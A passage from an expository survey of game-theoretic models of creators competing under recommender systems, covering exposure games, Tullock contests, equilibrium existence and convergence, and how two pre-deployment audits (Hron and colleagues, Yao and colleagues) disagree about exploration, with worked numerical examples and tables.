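Uniform content need not be a compromise, either. The unit-length rule favours compromise. Averaged over users, the item at (0.919, 0.394) scores 0.76, against 0.70 for the one at (1, 0). If an item's coordinates had to add up to 1 instead, the compromise (0.7, 0.3) would score only 0.58. *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya, Vangala and colleagues, 2024) uses this second kind of limit, as if creators divided a fixed amount of content among features. It also rewards creators for how well an item suits the users who see it, not only for being seen. At equilibrium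 each creator then concentrates on a single feature. In experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, higher temperatures still made content more alike and lower ones made it more specialised. But in the two-group example, a high temperature would lead every creator to choose (1, 0) under these assumptions, and nobody would make anything for the smaller group.

### From a street of shops to an embedding

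*Stability in Competition* (Hotelling, 1929) is the earliest precursor of the exposure game. In its model, two sellers choose where to stand along a street, and customers walk to the nearer one. Both sellers end up next to the median customer. The exposure game is the same game when there are two creators, two-dimensional embeddings without negative entries, and a hardmax. The street then corresponds to the range of angles between (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the example, both creators choose (1, 0) when τ = 0 because the median user belongs to the larger group.

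Hotelling's sellers also set prices, and *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* (d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse) showed that this invalidates his clustering result, because no equilibrium in prices exists when the sellers are too close together. This objection matters little for a free, ad-funded feed, but it would apply if creators charged for access. *The Principle of Minimum Differentiation Holds under Sufficient Heterogeneity* (de Palma, Thisse and colleagues, 1985) restored the clustering result for any number of firms, provided that consumers' tastes vary enough. Varied tastes make customers less sensitive to small differences in location, as a high τ does, so this result is close to the crowding theorem, which came 37 years later.

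However, a street has no recommender. *From Recommendation Systems to Facility Location Games* (2018) points out that sending each user to the nearest item is best for users only if the items stay where they are. Matching users differently changes what creators earn from each position, which may lead them to make better content.

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, asked how far a platform can go with this. Their creators pick from a finite catalogue, and the recommender must be fair in four ways. It never shows a user an item worth nothing to that user, it treats equally good items equally, it decides for each user separately, and it favours the best item over the rest. No such rule can guarantee a pure equilibrium if it always shows something. Their proof works like rock, paper, scissors. With illustrative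 numbers, let two creators choose among these items:

| | Value to user 1 | Value to user 2 | Value to user 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Item 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Item 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Item 1 beats item 2 with two of the three users, item 2 beats item 3, and item 3 beats item 1. If exposure is proportional to value (the Tullock rule with r = 1), the better item in each pair gets 56% of the exposure, so some creator always has a reason to switch. The same is true of the softmax, even though it breaks the first fairness condition by giving even worthless items some exposure. At τ = 1 the better item gets 50.5%, so the incentive to switch is weak.

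Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz avoid the problem with a recommender that sometimes shows nothing. Their "Shapley mediator" draws a random threshold between 0 and 1 and picks at random among the items whose value to the user reaches it. A pure equilibrium then always exists, and creators will reach one if they keep switching, one at a time, to items that do better for them. In one of their examples, a creator facing a rival worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 to three users can offer an item worth 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 or one worth 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. If the recommender always shows the best match, the creator does better with the first item, which narrowly wins two users, and total satisfaction is 2. Under the Shapley mediator, the creator does better with the second, and the total is 2.145 even though users sometimes see nothing. In other cases users can lose heavily, and Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove that if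 seeing nothing is worth nothing, there is no limit to the loss relative to the best possible outcome. The loss is also unlimited when the recommender always shows the best match.

### Full control and full information

Hron and colleagues replaced the finite catalogue with a continuous space. This let them study the embeddings that real recommenders use, but it requires assuming that creators can reach every point. Later work in the same tradition keeps this assumption. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that every point in the space corresponds to a valid document.

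The two-group example depends on creators having full control over their items. Suppose one group wants a horror film and the other a nursery rhyme, so nobody can make the compromise item and creators can choose only (1, 0) or (0, 1). Both creators then choose (1, 0) at every finite temperature, since one who switched to the smaller group would always get less than half the exposure. The smaller group's match is therefore zero, compared with 0.394 under full control at τ = 1. An auditor could reduce the error from assuming full control by allowing only positions near existing content, but this would rule out anything new.

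The other demanding assumption is that creators have full information. An auditor who computes the equilibrium from the platform's embeddings assumes that creators know what the platform knows. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024) identifies the gap between what platforms and creators know as the primary cause of poor outcomes for users, because creators cannot see which users are badly served. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) also describes this gap as a key source of inefficiency, and adds that platforms may be unable to close it without revealing personal data or information about competitors.

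A model that assumes creators have full information will therefore tend to predict content in niches that real creators never discover. Creators who can't see demand can still see what ranks well, and Reinman and colleagues cite earlier findings that web publishers imitate documents that previously ranked highly. Such imitation would make content more alike for reasons unrelated to τ.

Reinman and colleagues defend full information by arguing that it isolates the effect of the ranking rule from that of creators' mistaken beliefs. That defence is fair if the audit is meant to find out what an algorithm rewards, but weaker if it is meant to forecast what people will make. Hron and colleagues also acknowledge that their model omits the way many systems deliberately vary the items in a list. Reinman and colleagues show that two common ways of doing so can leave creators without a pure equilibrium,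 and they construct alternatives that guarantee one.

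## Running the audit on film and music data

Hron and colleagues tried the audit on two public datasets. MovieLens-100K holds 100,000 ratings that 943 users gave to 1,682 films, or about 6% of the possible user-film pairs. The LastFM data cover 13,698 users and the musicians they listen to. Neither dataset records how creators respond to a recommender, so Hron and colleagues used the data only for the audience and simulated the creators who compete for it.

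### From ratings to competing creators

Hron and colleagues used matrix factorisation, which gives every user and item an embedding and adjusts them until their inner products come close to the known ratings. They fitted an ordinary version, in which embeddings may contain negative numbers, and a non-negative version. They then froze the user embeddings and gave each user equal weight.

They put 10 or 100 creators, with one item each, into this space. At every step, the program calculated which small movement would raise each creator's exposure fastest, given the others' latest positions, and then moved all the creators at once. As in the theorem for two creators, contested users influence these movements most. The program stopped when positions barely changed, which happened within 50,000 steps in every run.

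The embeddings had 3 or 50 dimensions and the temperature τ was 0.01, 0.1 or 1. With two kinds of factorisation and two numbers of creators, this gave 24 combinations per dataset. For each combination, Hron and colleagues fitted the recommender from five random seeds and ran the search ten times per fit. They chose these settings from a wider preliminary sweep, with up to 1,500 creators, as representative of the effects they report. The whole project used over 50,000 processor hours, which a large platform could easily supply.

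Finally, they screened the end points with a second-derivative test, which checks whether exposure curves downwards in every direction the creator could move. This was needed because no small move from an end point raises exposure to first order, but the point could still be a trough rather than a peak. The main results include all runs in which the test did not rule out a peak. Keeping only the runs with a confirmed peak made little difference for LastFM but removed a noticeable number of MovieLens runs.

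### What the simulated creators made

At τ = 1, creators crowded together on both datasets, regardless of the embedding dimension and the number of creators. This agrees with the crowding theorem, which doesn't give the temperature needed for a particular audience. The experiments add that a temperature of 1 was high enough for both audiences.

At lower temperatures, a few creators sometimes merged into small groups. No theorem predicts this, and Hron and colleagues suspect that it comes from moving all creators at the same time. Two creators who land on the same spot then get identical instructions, so they never separate. Real creators do not all move at the same time, so I would not read much into these groups.

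The findings about gender are also observations that no theorem supports. Men make up 71% of the MovieLens users. Hron and colleagues took each user's best match among the creators' items, then compared the median for men with the median for women. Embeddings of 50 numbers favoured men more than embeddings of 3 did, presumably because a more flexible model allows finer targeting. Non-negative factorisation in particular rewarded content that was more skewed towards men than the existing films.

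They also counted how many items had a man as their best-matching user and how many had a woman. This count is harder to interpret because men would lead by 71% to 29%, or 42 percentage points, even if each item's best match were a random user.

For LastFM, Hron and colleagues looked at the real musicians whose embeddings were closest to each simulated item. Higher dimension again favoured content more typical of male artists, and ordinary factorisation at high temperatures gave men a marked advantage. They suggest this may be because the data contains more men and the recommender is trained to minimise its average error.

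The same τ spreads exposure less when user embeddings are longer, so if length changes with dimension, part of the difference between dimensions 3 and 50 may come from a difference in effective temperature. Also, when all the creators end up in the same place, the 100 items provide only one independent observation per fit of the recommender, so the effective sample size is five.

Hron and colleagues did not compare any of these predictions with what real creators later made. They say that such tests are harder because academics lack access to private platforms. MovieLens could hardly have provided such a test, since it is a research site and film studios do not make films to suit its recommender.

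### Peaks that are not equilibria

The search looks for local approximate equilibria, in which no creator can gain more than a tiny amount by making a small change. Two of the earlier examples show what the second-derivative test can and cannot detect.

Suppose there are four creators and two equal groups of users, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), with τ = 0.25. If all four creators start in the same place, they get the same update at every step and stop halfway between the groups. But a creator who turns slightly towards either group gains exposure, so the test rejects this point. The same point would pass at any τ above about 0.35.

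In an example with two creators and τ = 0.05, 70% of users are at (1, 0) and 30% are at (0, 1). If both creators choose the average direction, the test confirms a peak, even though either one could raise its exposure from 0.5 to 0.584 by jumping to (1, 0).

An auditor can look for such jumps with little computation. For each creator, the auditor keeps the rivals fixed and calculates the exposure the creator would get at the position of every existing item and in the direction of every user. On MovieLens, this means testing 2,625 positions per creator. If any jump raises a creator's exposure, the end point is not an equilibrium, but finding no such jump does not prove that it is one.

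The search also gives each creator a single item, so it cannot find equilibria in which creators divide their time among several kinds of content. Hron and colleagues know of no method for finding such equilibria in exposure games with many creators.

### How hard an exact answer is

At τ = 0, the gradient is no use for deciding which way to move an item, because exposure stays constant as the item moves and then jumps when it overtakes a rival. For two creators limited to a fixed list of positions, linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds a mixed equilibrium. But the list quickly becomes too long as embeddings grow. With ten grid points per angle, it has 100 positions for embeddings of 3 numbers and 10⁴⁹ for embeddings of 50.

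The only method that Hron and colleagues know for unrestricted positions involves an NP-complete problem, which no known method solves quickly in every large case. This makes their method slow, but a faster one may exist. The closest proven result is for games in which players pick points on a network and win whatever lies nearest to them. *Nash equilibria in Voronoi games on graphs* proves that deciding whether such a game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete. An embedding space has more structure than an arbitrary network, so the proof does not automatically apply to it.

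Tullock contests can also be hard, for a different reason. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) allows each player to have its own productivity and its own exponent r. When every r is at most 1, each player's best share falls smoothly as total output rises. Only one total makes the shares add up to 1, and a computer can find it by repeatedly halving the search range. When every r is above 2, there is no pure equilibrium. Any active player would need more than half the prize, so only one could be active, and that player would cut its effort until others came back in.

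The hard cases have many players with r between 1 and 2, because each of these players drops out abruptly instead of gradually. In the earlier example of three identical creators with r = 1.6 and a prize of 1, two creators put in effort of 0.4 each, for a total output of 2 × 0.4^1.6, or 0.46. An active creator stays in as long as total output is at most 0.56, and an inactive one stays out as long as the others produce at least 0.35. A total of 0.46 meets both conditions, so both choices are stable and any of the three could be the one left out.

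With 20 such creators there are about a million possible sets of active ones, and with 60 there are about 10¹⁸. He and colleagues prove that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete once the number of such creators grows faster than the logarithm of the total number of creators. They also give a method for finding approximate equilibria. Its running time grows roughly as n⁴/ε², so it takes about 16 times as long with twice as many creators and about four times as long with half the permitted error.

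These results do not apply directly to Hron and colleagues' game, where creators choose a position at no cost, but they become relevant once an audit includes effort. Steep costs then make the contest easier to solve, because r/ρ replaces r, where ρ is the cost exponent. A contest with r = 1.6 and ρ = 2 behaves like one with r = 0.8, which is easy to solve.

### Whether creators would get there

Creators may never reach an equilibrium, even one that a computer finds easily. Ghosh and Goldberg (2023), in *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests*, study the Tullock contest at r = 1, which has exactly one equilibrium. If players take turns switching to their best response, they converge when their costs are equal but may not when costs differ, even with only two players.

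Suppose two creators compete for a prize of 1, and the stronger has a unit cost of 1 and the weaker a unit cost of 8. In equilibrium their efforts are 0.099 and 0.012. If the weaker starts at 0.020 instead, the stronger replies with 0.121, and the weaker cuts back to 0.002. The stronger then relaxes to 0.040, and the weaker climbs to 0.031. The stronger raises its effort to 0.144, and the weaker drops out. With no competition left, the stronger cuts its effort to almost nothing, and the weaker returns. Small departures from equilibrium grow in this way whenever one cost is more than about 5.8 times the other, as can be shown by comparing the slopes of the two best replies.

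Slower adjustment solves the problem. In *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs*, Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2024) prove that players who move gradually towards their best replies always approach the equilibrium, however much their costs differ. The result requires that the cost of an extra unit of output never falls as output rises. They prove it by showing that total regret, the sum of what each player could still gain by switching to its best reply, shrinks to zero. In the example, both creators settle down if each moves only a tenth of the way towards its best reply at each step.

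*On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2024) has a similar result for creators who choose content. It covers share rules that divide exposure in proportion to a function of relevance that never gets steeper. Under these rules, creators converge if each learns to do about as well, on average, as the best single choice in hindsight. The result doesn't cover the softmax because its exponential function keeps getting steeper.

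When creators choose topics, the share rule can determine whether their choices settle. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz, 2018) models authors who each write on a single topic and are better at some topics than others. If the best document on a topic gets all of that topic's readers, authors who keep making profitable switches, one at a time, always reach a pure equilibrium. If exposure is proportional to quality or follows the softmax, they can cycle through the same choices.

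The following numbers fit their proof. Cooking attracts 51% of users, comedy 25% and travel 24%, and exposure within a topic is proportional to quality. Creator 1 makes only cooking videos, of quality 1. The other creators can each choose between two topics, with the quality of their videos given in parentheses. Creator 2 can make cooking (1) or comedy (0.8), creator 3 can make cooking (0.8) or travel (0.2), and creator 4 can make comedy (0.2) or travel (0.8). At the start, creator 4 makes comedy and the others make cooking.

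| Who switches | From | To | Exposure before | Exposure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creator 2 | Cooking | Comedy | 18.2% | 20.0% |
| Creator 3 | Cooking | Travel | 22.7% | 24.0% |
| Creator 4 | Comedy | Travel | 5.0% | 19.2% |
| Creator 2 | Comedy | Cooking | 25.0% | 25.5% |
| Creator 3 | Travel | Cooking | 4.8% | 14.6% |
| Creator 4 | Travel | Comedy | 24.0% | 25.0% |

After six profitable switches, every creator is back where they started. Yet the game has two pure equilibria, and the creators would have reached one immediately if creator 3 had moved first, from cooking to travel.

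That equilibrium is bad for users, with an average quality of 0.61, because the weakest comedy and travel videos have no competition. In the other equilibrium, creator 2 makes comedy, creator 3 cooking and creator 4 travel, and average quality is 0.86. If the best video on each topic got all the exposure, the creators would always reach an equilibrium, but it would always be the one with average quality 0.61.

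The convergence theorem requires each document to compete for only one topic. In an exposure game, each item competes for every user at once, and an equilibrium may not exist if the recommender always shows the best match. *On the Power of Strategic Corpus Enrichment in Content Creation Games* (2024) relates this lack of equilibrium to Colonel Blotto games, in which two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields.

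Acharya and colleagues used MovieLens data to measure how often creators settle when they care about engagement as well as exposure. Their program let one creator at a time switch to the best single feature, and stopped when no creator could gain by switching. They tried 360 cases, with 2 to 100 creators and 5 to 100 features.

| Share rule | Cases that settled, out of 360 |
|---|---|
| Softmax, τ from 0.1 to 100 | 360 at each temperature |
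| Softmax, τ = 0.01 | 342 |
| Exposure proportional to match | 357 |
| Best match only | 269 |
| Softmax among the top 20, τ = 0.1 | 182 |
| Softmax among the top 10, τ = 0.1 | 147 |

The results for shortened lists overstate how often creators settle. In 120 cases there were at most 20 creators, so the top-20 limit had no effect, and all 120 cases settled. Only 62 of the other 240 settled. Live feeds also leave out most items, so a model that gives every item some exposure may make creators look more settled than they would be. The program considered only single features, and the theorem that justifies this shortcut does not cover shortened lists, so some of the settled cases may not be true equilibria.

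Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, found much the same for websites that compete for citations in AI-generated answers. In this setting the target can change, because the answer depends on what the websites publish. Creators usually settled under the softmax in simulations, but they do not always settle, and giving all the credit to the closest document can leave no pure equilibrium. Rules that made creators settle sometimes served users and creators significantly worse than other rules.

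### What to report when there are several equilibria, or none

In the cooking example, an auditor who runs only one search could report an average quality of either 0.61 or 0.86, depending on which equilibrium it finds. An honest report gives both numbers and describes who makes what in each case. Averaging them gives 0.73, which describes neither equilibrium. Equilibria count as one if they differ only in which of several identical creators holds which position, because the content is the same.

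The share of searches that reach an equilibrium depends on where the searches start, so it can't be treated as the equilibrium's probability. For a forecast, it makes more sense to start from the embeddings of existing content than from random positions, because creators won't be at random positions on launch day. Random starts and changes to the order in which creators move are still useful for finding out whether other outcomes exist. If content becomes more alike from every start and in every order, the auditor can report that with some confidence, at least as a finding about the model.

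The auditor should also measure how close each end point is to equilibrium. The largest gain any creator could make by jumping elsewhere is an easy measure to understand, and total regret adds up these gains across all creators. In the example with two groups of users, the auditor would report that the search settled but that a creator could still raise its exposure by at least 17%. The auditor should also report how many runs failed the second-derivative test or never settled, since leaving them out makes the model look more predictable than it is.

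Dekel and colleagues calculate how well users and creators do along the whole path, so an audit has something to report even when creators never settle. In the six-step cycle, average quality moves between 0.53 and 0.87, counting a topic that nobody covers as zero. At four of the six stages, one topic has no videos, first travel and later comedy. A platform could act on that warning without knowing where the creators would end up.

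## How much creators produce when exposure depends on relevance

Creators in an exposure game choose what to make at no cost, so the game cannot predict that they will make less. Yao and colleagues, from the University of Virginia, Meta and the University of Chicago, built a model that can, and they also present it as a pre-deployment audit tool. Each creator in the model keeps to one niche and chooses only how much to publish. They call the model Cournot Content Creation Competition, after Cournot's 1838 model of firms that compete by choosing quantities. They motivate it with evidence that includes a field experiment and confidential Instagram data in which creators who got more exposure posted more.

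### The share rule

Let wᵢⱼ, a number between 0 and 1, be the relevance of creator i to user j, and let xᵢ be the number of videos creator i publishes in a month. Each user has one unit of attention, and creator i gets this part of user j's:

xᵢ·exp(wᵢⱼ/τ) / [x₁·exp(w₁ⱼ/τ) + … + xₙ·exp(wₙⱼ/τ)]

A creator's payoff is the sum of these parts over all users, minus the cost of making xᵢ videos. The formula describes a recommender that applies the softmax to individual videos, so a creator with twice as many videos gets twice the weight. The platform may set a different τ for each user.

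For any one user, this is a Tullock contest with r = 1 in which each creator's output has a fixed weight, exp(wᵢⱼ/τ). Contest theorists call such a weight a multiplicative bias. In *Competition among Pairwise Lottery Contests* (2023), the organiser of a contest chooses the biases to get more effort from the contestants. Because each user has a separate contest, a newcomer takes the most exposure from similar creators, and the plain Tullock rule does not capture this. The x could also stand for quality instead of volume, as in *Entry Barriers in Content Markets*, which makes the same comparison with the Tullock contest.

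The temperature τ has a different role here than in the exposure game, where a creator's effort was the exponential of the score and 1/τ was the contest's decisiveness. Here effort is volume, and its exponent is 1 at every temperature, so lowering τ only increases the advantage that relevance gives.

Yao and colleagues allow for random errors in the recommender's estimates of relevance, but assume that the errors have the same spread for every creator. On average, the errors then multiply all the weights by the same factor, so they drop out of the formula. Real recommenders have less information about new creators than about established ones, so the factors would differ.

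### Why there is only one equilibrium

Yao and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one pure equilibrium, provided that the cost of making one more video never falls as output rises. They do this by showing that the game is strictly monotone. In such a game, if creators start from two different sets of choices and each keeps adjusting in the direction that raises their own payoff, the two sets of choices move closer together.

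Three features of the share rule are enough to explain this: each extra video brings its creator less additional exposure than the one before, each extra video from rivals takes away less than the one before, and the creators' exposure always adds up to the same total. All three still hold when exposure is summed over any number of users with different tastes, so personalisation does not create extra equilibria. An auditor using this model therefore does not face the choice between several forecasts that arose in the cooking and comedy example.

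Monotonicity also helps determine whether creators would reach the equilibrium. Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos (2018), in *Bandit learning in concave N-person games*, study players who see only their own payoffs and may not know they have rivals. If these players learn by a standard method called mirror descent, they reach the equilibrium with probability 1 in a monotone game. In other games, learners of this general kind may cycle forever, even if they know exactly which small changes would raise their payoffs.

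The result is about creators who adjust gradually. Creators who jump straight to their best reply can still cycle in a monotone game, as the two creators with unit costs of 1 and 8 did. *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (Ghosh, 2023) shows that identical creators who jump, by contrast, converge very quickly. The gradual adjustment that Elkind and colleagues studied is also fast, with each further decimal place of accuracy taking about the same additional time. Both speed results cover a single Tullock contest, not a platform whose users have different tastes. An auditor cannot use any of these results to work out how many months convergence would take. A creator who reconsiders output once a month gets twelve noisy observations a year, and the recommender will probably change in the meantime.

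Uniqueness also depends on the assumption that no creator's work affects the quality of anyone else's. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) drops this assumption because many creators now use AI tools that draw on other people's content, so one creator's extra effort may improve the work of everyone who uses such a tool. The paper shows that a pure equilibrium may then not exist under the Tullock rule, applied to the resulting quality. It restores one by giving each creator a reward that depends only on that creator's own quality, up to a fixed maximum share. The platform then has to leave some attention unallocated when quality is low.

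### Sharper matching, less content

The main theorem covers the case where all users have the same tastes and creators differ in relevance. As τ falls, user satisfaction (the average relevance of what users see) always rises, but total output falls once τ is below some level. Yao and colleagues say they could not prove this for users with different tastes.

Suppose there are two creators, with relevance 1 and 0, one unit of traffic, and a cost of 1 per unit of output. Write a for exp(1/τ). The first creator's exposure is a·x₁/(a·x₁ + x₂), and an extra unit of output raises it at the rate a·x₂/(a·x₁ + x₂)². For the second creator the rate is a·x₁/(a·x₁ + x₂)². Both rates must equal 1, the cost of a unit, so x₁ = x₂ and each creator produces

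x = a/(1 + a)²

| 1/τ | Each creator's output | Total output | User satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.393 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.210 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.99 |

At 1/τ = 2, the relevant creator already has 88% of the exposure and can gain little by publishing more. The other creator's videos each have about a seventh of the weight of the relevant creator's, so an extra one gets little exposure. Both creators cut back by the same amount despite their unequal exposure.

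The same reasoning works for any number of creators and users. If creator i has a share p of a user's exposure, a 1% increase in that creator's output raises the share by about p(1 − p)%, measured in percentage points. Exposure games contain the same expression, and there it meant that contested users have the most influence on which topics creators choose. Here it means that contested users are the ones worth publishing more for. When cost is proportional to x^ρ, adding up all the creators' equilibrium conditions gives

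total spending on content = (1/ρ) × the sum over users of (1 − H)

where H is the sum of the squares of the creators' shares of that user's exposure. (Competition authorities use the same index to measure how concentrated a market is.) Spending is therefore highest when every user's exposure is evenly divided, and it shrinks towards zero as each user comes to see a single creator.

This also explains why, in the theorem, output falls only below some τ. If the more relevant creator has a unit cost of 2 and the other a unit cost of 1, the lower-cost creator gets two-thirds of the exposure when relevance doesn't count. Giving some weight to relevance makes the contest more even, and total output rises from 0.333 to a peak of 0.375 at a τ of about 1.4. As τ falls further, output returns to 0.333 at 0.72 and drops to 0.25 at 0.5. *Optimal tie-breaking rules* (2023) summarises and extends the large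 literature in contest theory on "levelling the playing field" in this way. In the contests it studies, effort falls when the stronger player is more likely to win a tie. An auditor who does not know creators' costs cannot tell which side of the peak a platform is on.

The gap in relevance matters as much as τ. At τ = 0.05, two creators with unit costs each produce 0.197 if their relevance differs by 0.05, but only 0.007 if it differs by 0.25. A large platform has many near-substitutes for most videos, so its creators may keep competing at values of τ that would end competition in a small model. An auditor who runs the model on a small sample of creators removes most of these near-substitutes and will probably exaggerate the fall in output.

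*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which creators choose quality. If the platform recommends everything in a viewer's favourite category, regardless of quality, creators make no effort and viewers leave. Requiring a minimum quality for exposure partly solves this problem. The most profitable algorithm also shows some viewers content that isn't worth their time, because the exposure motivates creators whose work other viewers enjoy. Like exploration, this makes recommendations worse for some viewers to get more from creators. However, only creators who deliver the required quality get the extra exposure, whereas a higher τ also helps creators who merely publish a lot.

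### The simulations

Yao and colleagues tested the theorem on audiences with varied tastes, using 1,000 users and 200 creators. In one version, they generated users and creators at random around 50 centres of taste. In the other, they took embeddings from MovieLens-1M, a larger set of film ratings than Hron and colleagues used in their audit, and had 200 randomly chosen films represent the creators. They rescaled relevance to between 0 and 1. Each creator's cost was c·x^1.5, with c drawn at random between 0.1 and 0.5.

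They first gave all users the same temperature and lowered it in steps, from 1 to 0.01 in one set of runs and from 0.5 to 0.005 in the other. As the temperature fell, satisfaction rose and total output dropped. Judging from their charts, output dropped by more than half over the full range. The theorem's conclusion therefore held in these examples even though users differed. The charts also show each creator's output, but they rank creators by output separately at each temperature, so they do not show whether any particular creator's output rose.

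Yao and colleagues then searched for the temperature that maximizes total satisfaction plus λ times total output, with λ = 0.5. They started from τ = 0.01, at which almost every user sees only the best match. After each change to the temperatures, they computed the new equilibrium and estimated which further change would help most. They based this estimate on a random tenth of the users because an exact calculation for all of them would be slow.

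The reported gain over the starting point is more than 20%. Judging by the charts, that figure seems to be for the MovieLens data, and the gain on the synthetic data seems somewhat smaller. Users who liked most creators about equally got more exploration, since a less relevant video is only slightly worse for them, while users with narrow tastes got more closely matched recommendations. But choosing a temperature for each user was only slightly better than choosing one for everybody. Nearly all of the benefit came from moving away from the extreme starting point, which a platform could do with a single setting.

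The gain also depends on λ. With λ = 0.1, the charts show an improvement of only about 2% on MovieLens and 4% on the synthetic data. The model offers no way to choose λ, because user satisfaction in it depends only on the mix of content. If every creator doubled output, users would be exactly as satisfied as before, so any benefit they get from a larger supply has to be included in the weight the platform puts on output.

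### Costs that nobody measured

The MovieLens data don't include the cost of publishing more, so Yao and colleagues had to assume the cost exponent ρ and the range of c. The exponent determines how strongly output responds. In the two-creator example, raising 1/τ from 0 to 2 cuts output by 58% when ρ = 1, by 44% when ρ = 1.5 and by 25% when ρ = 3. Satisfaction is the same in all three cases, so data on users would not show which exponent is right.

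The level of costs can change the recommendation itself. Suppose the platform in that example maximises satisfaction plus total output, so λ = 1.

| Cost per unit of output | Best τ | Relevant creator's exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | As close to 0 as possible | 100% |
| 1 | 0.91 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 62.5% |

For the same loss of satisfaction, exploration adds much more content when content is cheap to produce than when it is expensive. When it is expensive, the added content is too little to make up for the worse matches. An error of a factor of two in the assumed cost is therefore enough to change the conclusion from "don't explore" to "explore a good deal".

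Total output is also a questionable goal when costs differ, because it counts every video equally. With two creators and constant unit costs, both spend the same amount at every temperature. If the irrelevant creator can make videos at a tenth of the other's cost, it will therefore make ten of every eleven videos, and most of the total will be videos that users do not want.

### Two audits that disagree about exploration

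In *User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs*, a set of slides on the model, Yao explains that it differs from exposure games because creators choose how much time or effort to spend instead of what to produce. This difference is enough to reverse the advice.

| | Hron and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Creators choose | Topic, at no cost | Volume, at a cost |
| Held fixed | Volume | Topic and quality |
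| Pure equilibria | None, one or many | Always one |
| Effect of a high τ | Content becomes more alike | Creators publish more |
| Cannot detect | A fall in output | A loss of variety |

In both models, a higher τ makes relevance count for less, so creators who can change their relevance have less reason to serve a niche, and those who can't have more reason to compete on volume. The two audits don't contradict each other mathematically, but a platform that ran only one would miss one of these effects.

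The earlier example with four creators and two equal groups of users shows both effects. At τ = 0.25, two creators serve each group. If topics are fixed, a unit of output costs 1 and the whole audience provides one unit of traffic, the four creators produce 0.52 in total. Raising τ to 1 increases this by about a third, to 0.70. In the exposure game, the same change makes all four creators move to the middle and produce the same thing. If they can choose both topic and volume, they can settle in the middle with a total output of 0.75. Users then get more content than at τ = 0.25, but it suits them less well.

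Yao and colleagues sometimes also describe the fall in output as a loss of diversity. Their measure can't show such a loss, because it adds up videos of every kind and their model fixes each creator's niche. They acknowledge that the fixed niche may be too restrictive and suggest combining topic, quality and volume in future work.

The results for quality are different again. In *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity*, users see the best content when the top-ranked creator gets all the exposure, whatever the cost exponent ρ. But the best division for the average quality of everything creators make depends on ρ. All creators except the lowest-ranked should share exposure equally if ρ is above 1, while the top-ranked creator should get all of it if ρ is below 1. At ρ = 1, every division gives the same average quality as long as the lowest-ranked creator gets nothing. Dividing exposure by rank is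 not the same as raising τ, but in both cases the argument for spreading exposure depends on a cost that the platform would have to measure.

*Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics* (Kiyohara, Yao and Dean, 2025) has one author from each audit. They let the numbers of viewers and creators grow or shrink, and they warn against always recommending whatever suits viewers best at the moment. Spreading exposure among groups of creators can attract more creators, which in turn attracts more viewers. This is another argument for spreading exposure, but it concerns how many people take part, so it doesn't address Hron and colleagues' worry about what creators would make.

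For forecasting the first few weeks after a launch, a model in which creators choose how much to produce is probably more realistic than one in which they choose topics, because a creator can post less tomorrow but may need months to build an audience for a new subject. Over a year or two, the assumption that topics stay fixed becomes harder to defend. An auditor advising on exploration should therefore run both models and, where they disagree, find out whether creators on that platform actually change their volume or their topics.

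## Quality, clickbait and specialised content

Besides choosing a topic and how many videos to make, creators decide how good to make each video and how much to oversell it. Users want quality but not overselling. In a simple contest, effort is a single quantity, and the creator who puts in more of it wins. When effort can take several forms, the platform's formula determines which form is rewarded, and the result of an audit can reverse depending on what is measured.

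### When creators specialise

Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, add quality to the choice of topic. An item is again an embedding, here without negative entries, but creators can make it as long as they like. Its direction is its genre and its length is its quality. The recommender shows each user the item with the highest score, and a creator's payoff is

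number of users won − quality^ρ

where ρ is the cost exponent.

Like the all-pay auction, the game never has a pure equilibrium, so creators randomise. They may vary only the quality of their content, or its genre as well. Jagadeesan and colleagues call the second case specialisation.

Suppose two users are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). An item at (a, 0) gives the first user a score of a and costs a^ρ. An item at (a, a) gives both users that score, but its vector is √2 times as long, so it costs 2^(ρ/2) times as much. At ρ = 1 it costs 1.4 times as much and can reach twice as many users, so the broader item is worth making. At ρ = 4 it costs four times as much, which outweighs the extra users. At ρ = 2 the cost doubles, matching the largest possible gain in users, and Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that specialisation starts there. For two equal groups of users separated by an angle θ, the threshold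 is 2/(1 − cos θ), or 4 at 60 degrees and about 15 at 30 degrees. Groups with similar tastes will therefore share a genre unless the cost of quality rises very steeply.

The threshold also depends on how the costs of an item's attributes combine. If cost depends on the sum of the attributes instead of the item's length, (a, a) costs 2^ρ times as much as (a, 0), and specialisation starts as soon as ρ exceeds 1. If cost depends only on the strongest attribute, raising the second to the same level adds no cost, and there is always an equilibrium with one genre. An auditor therefore can't tell from ρ alone whether creators will specialise.

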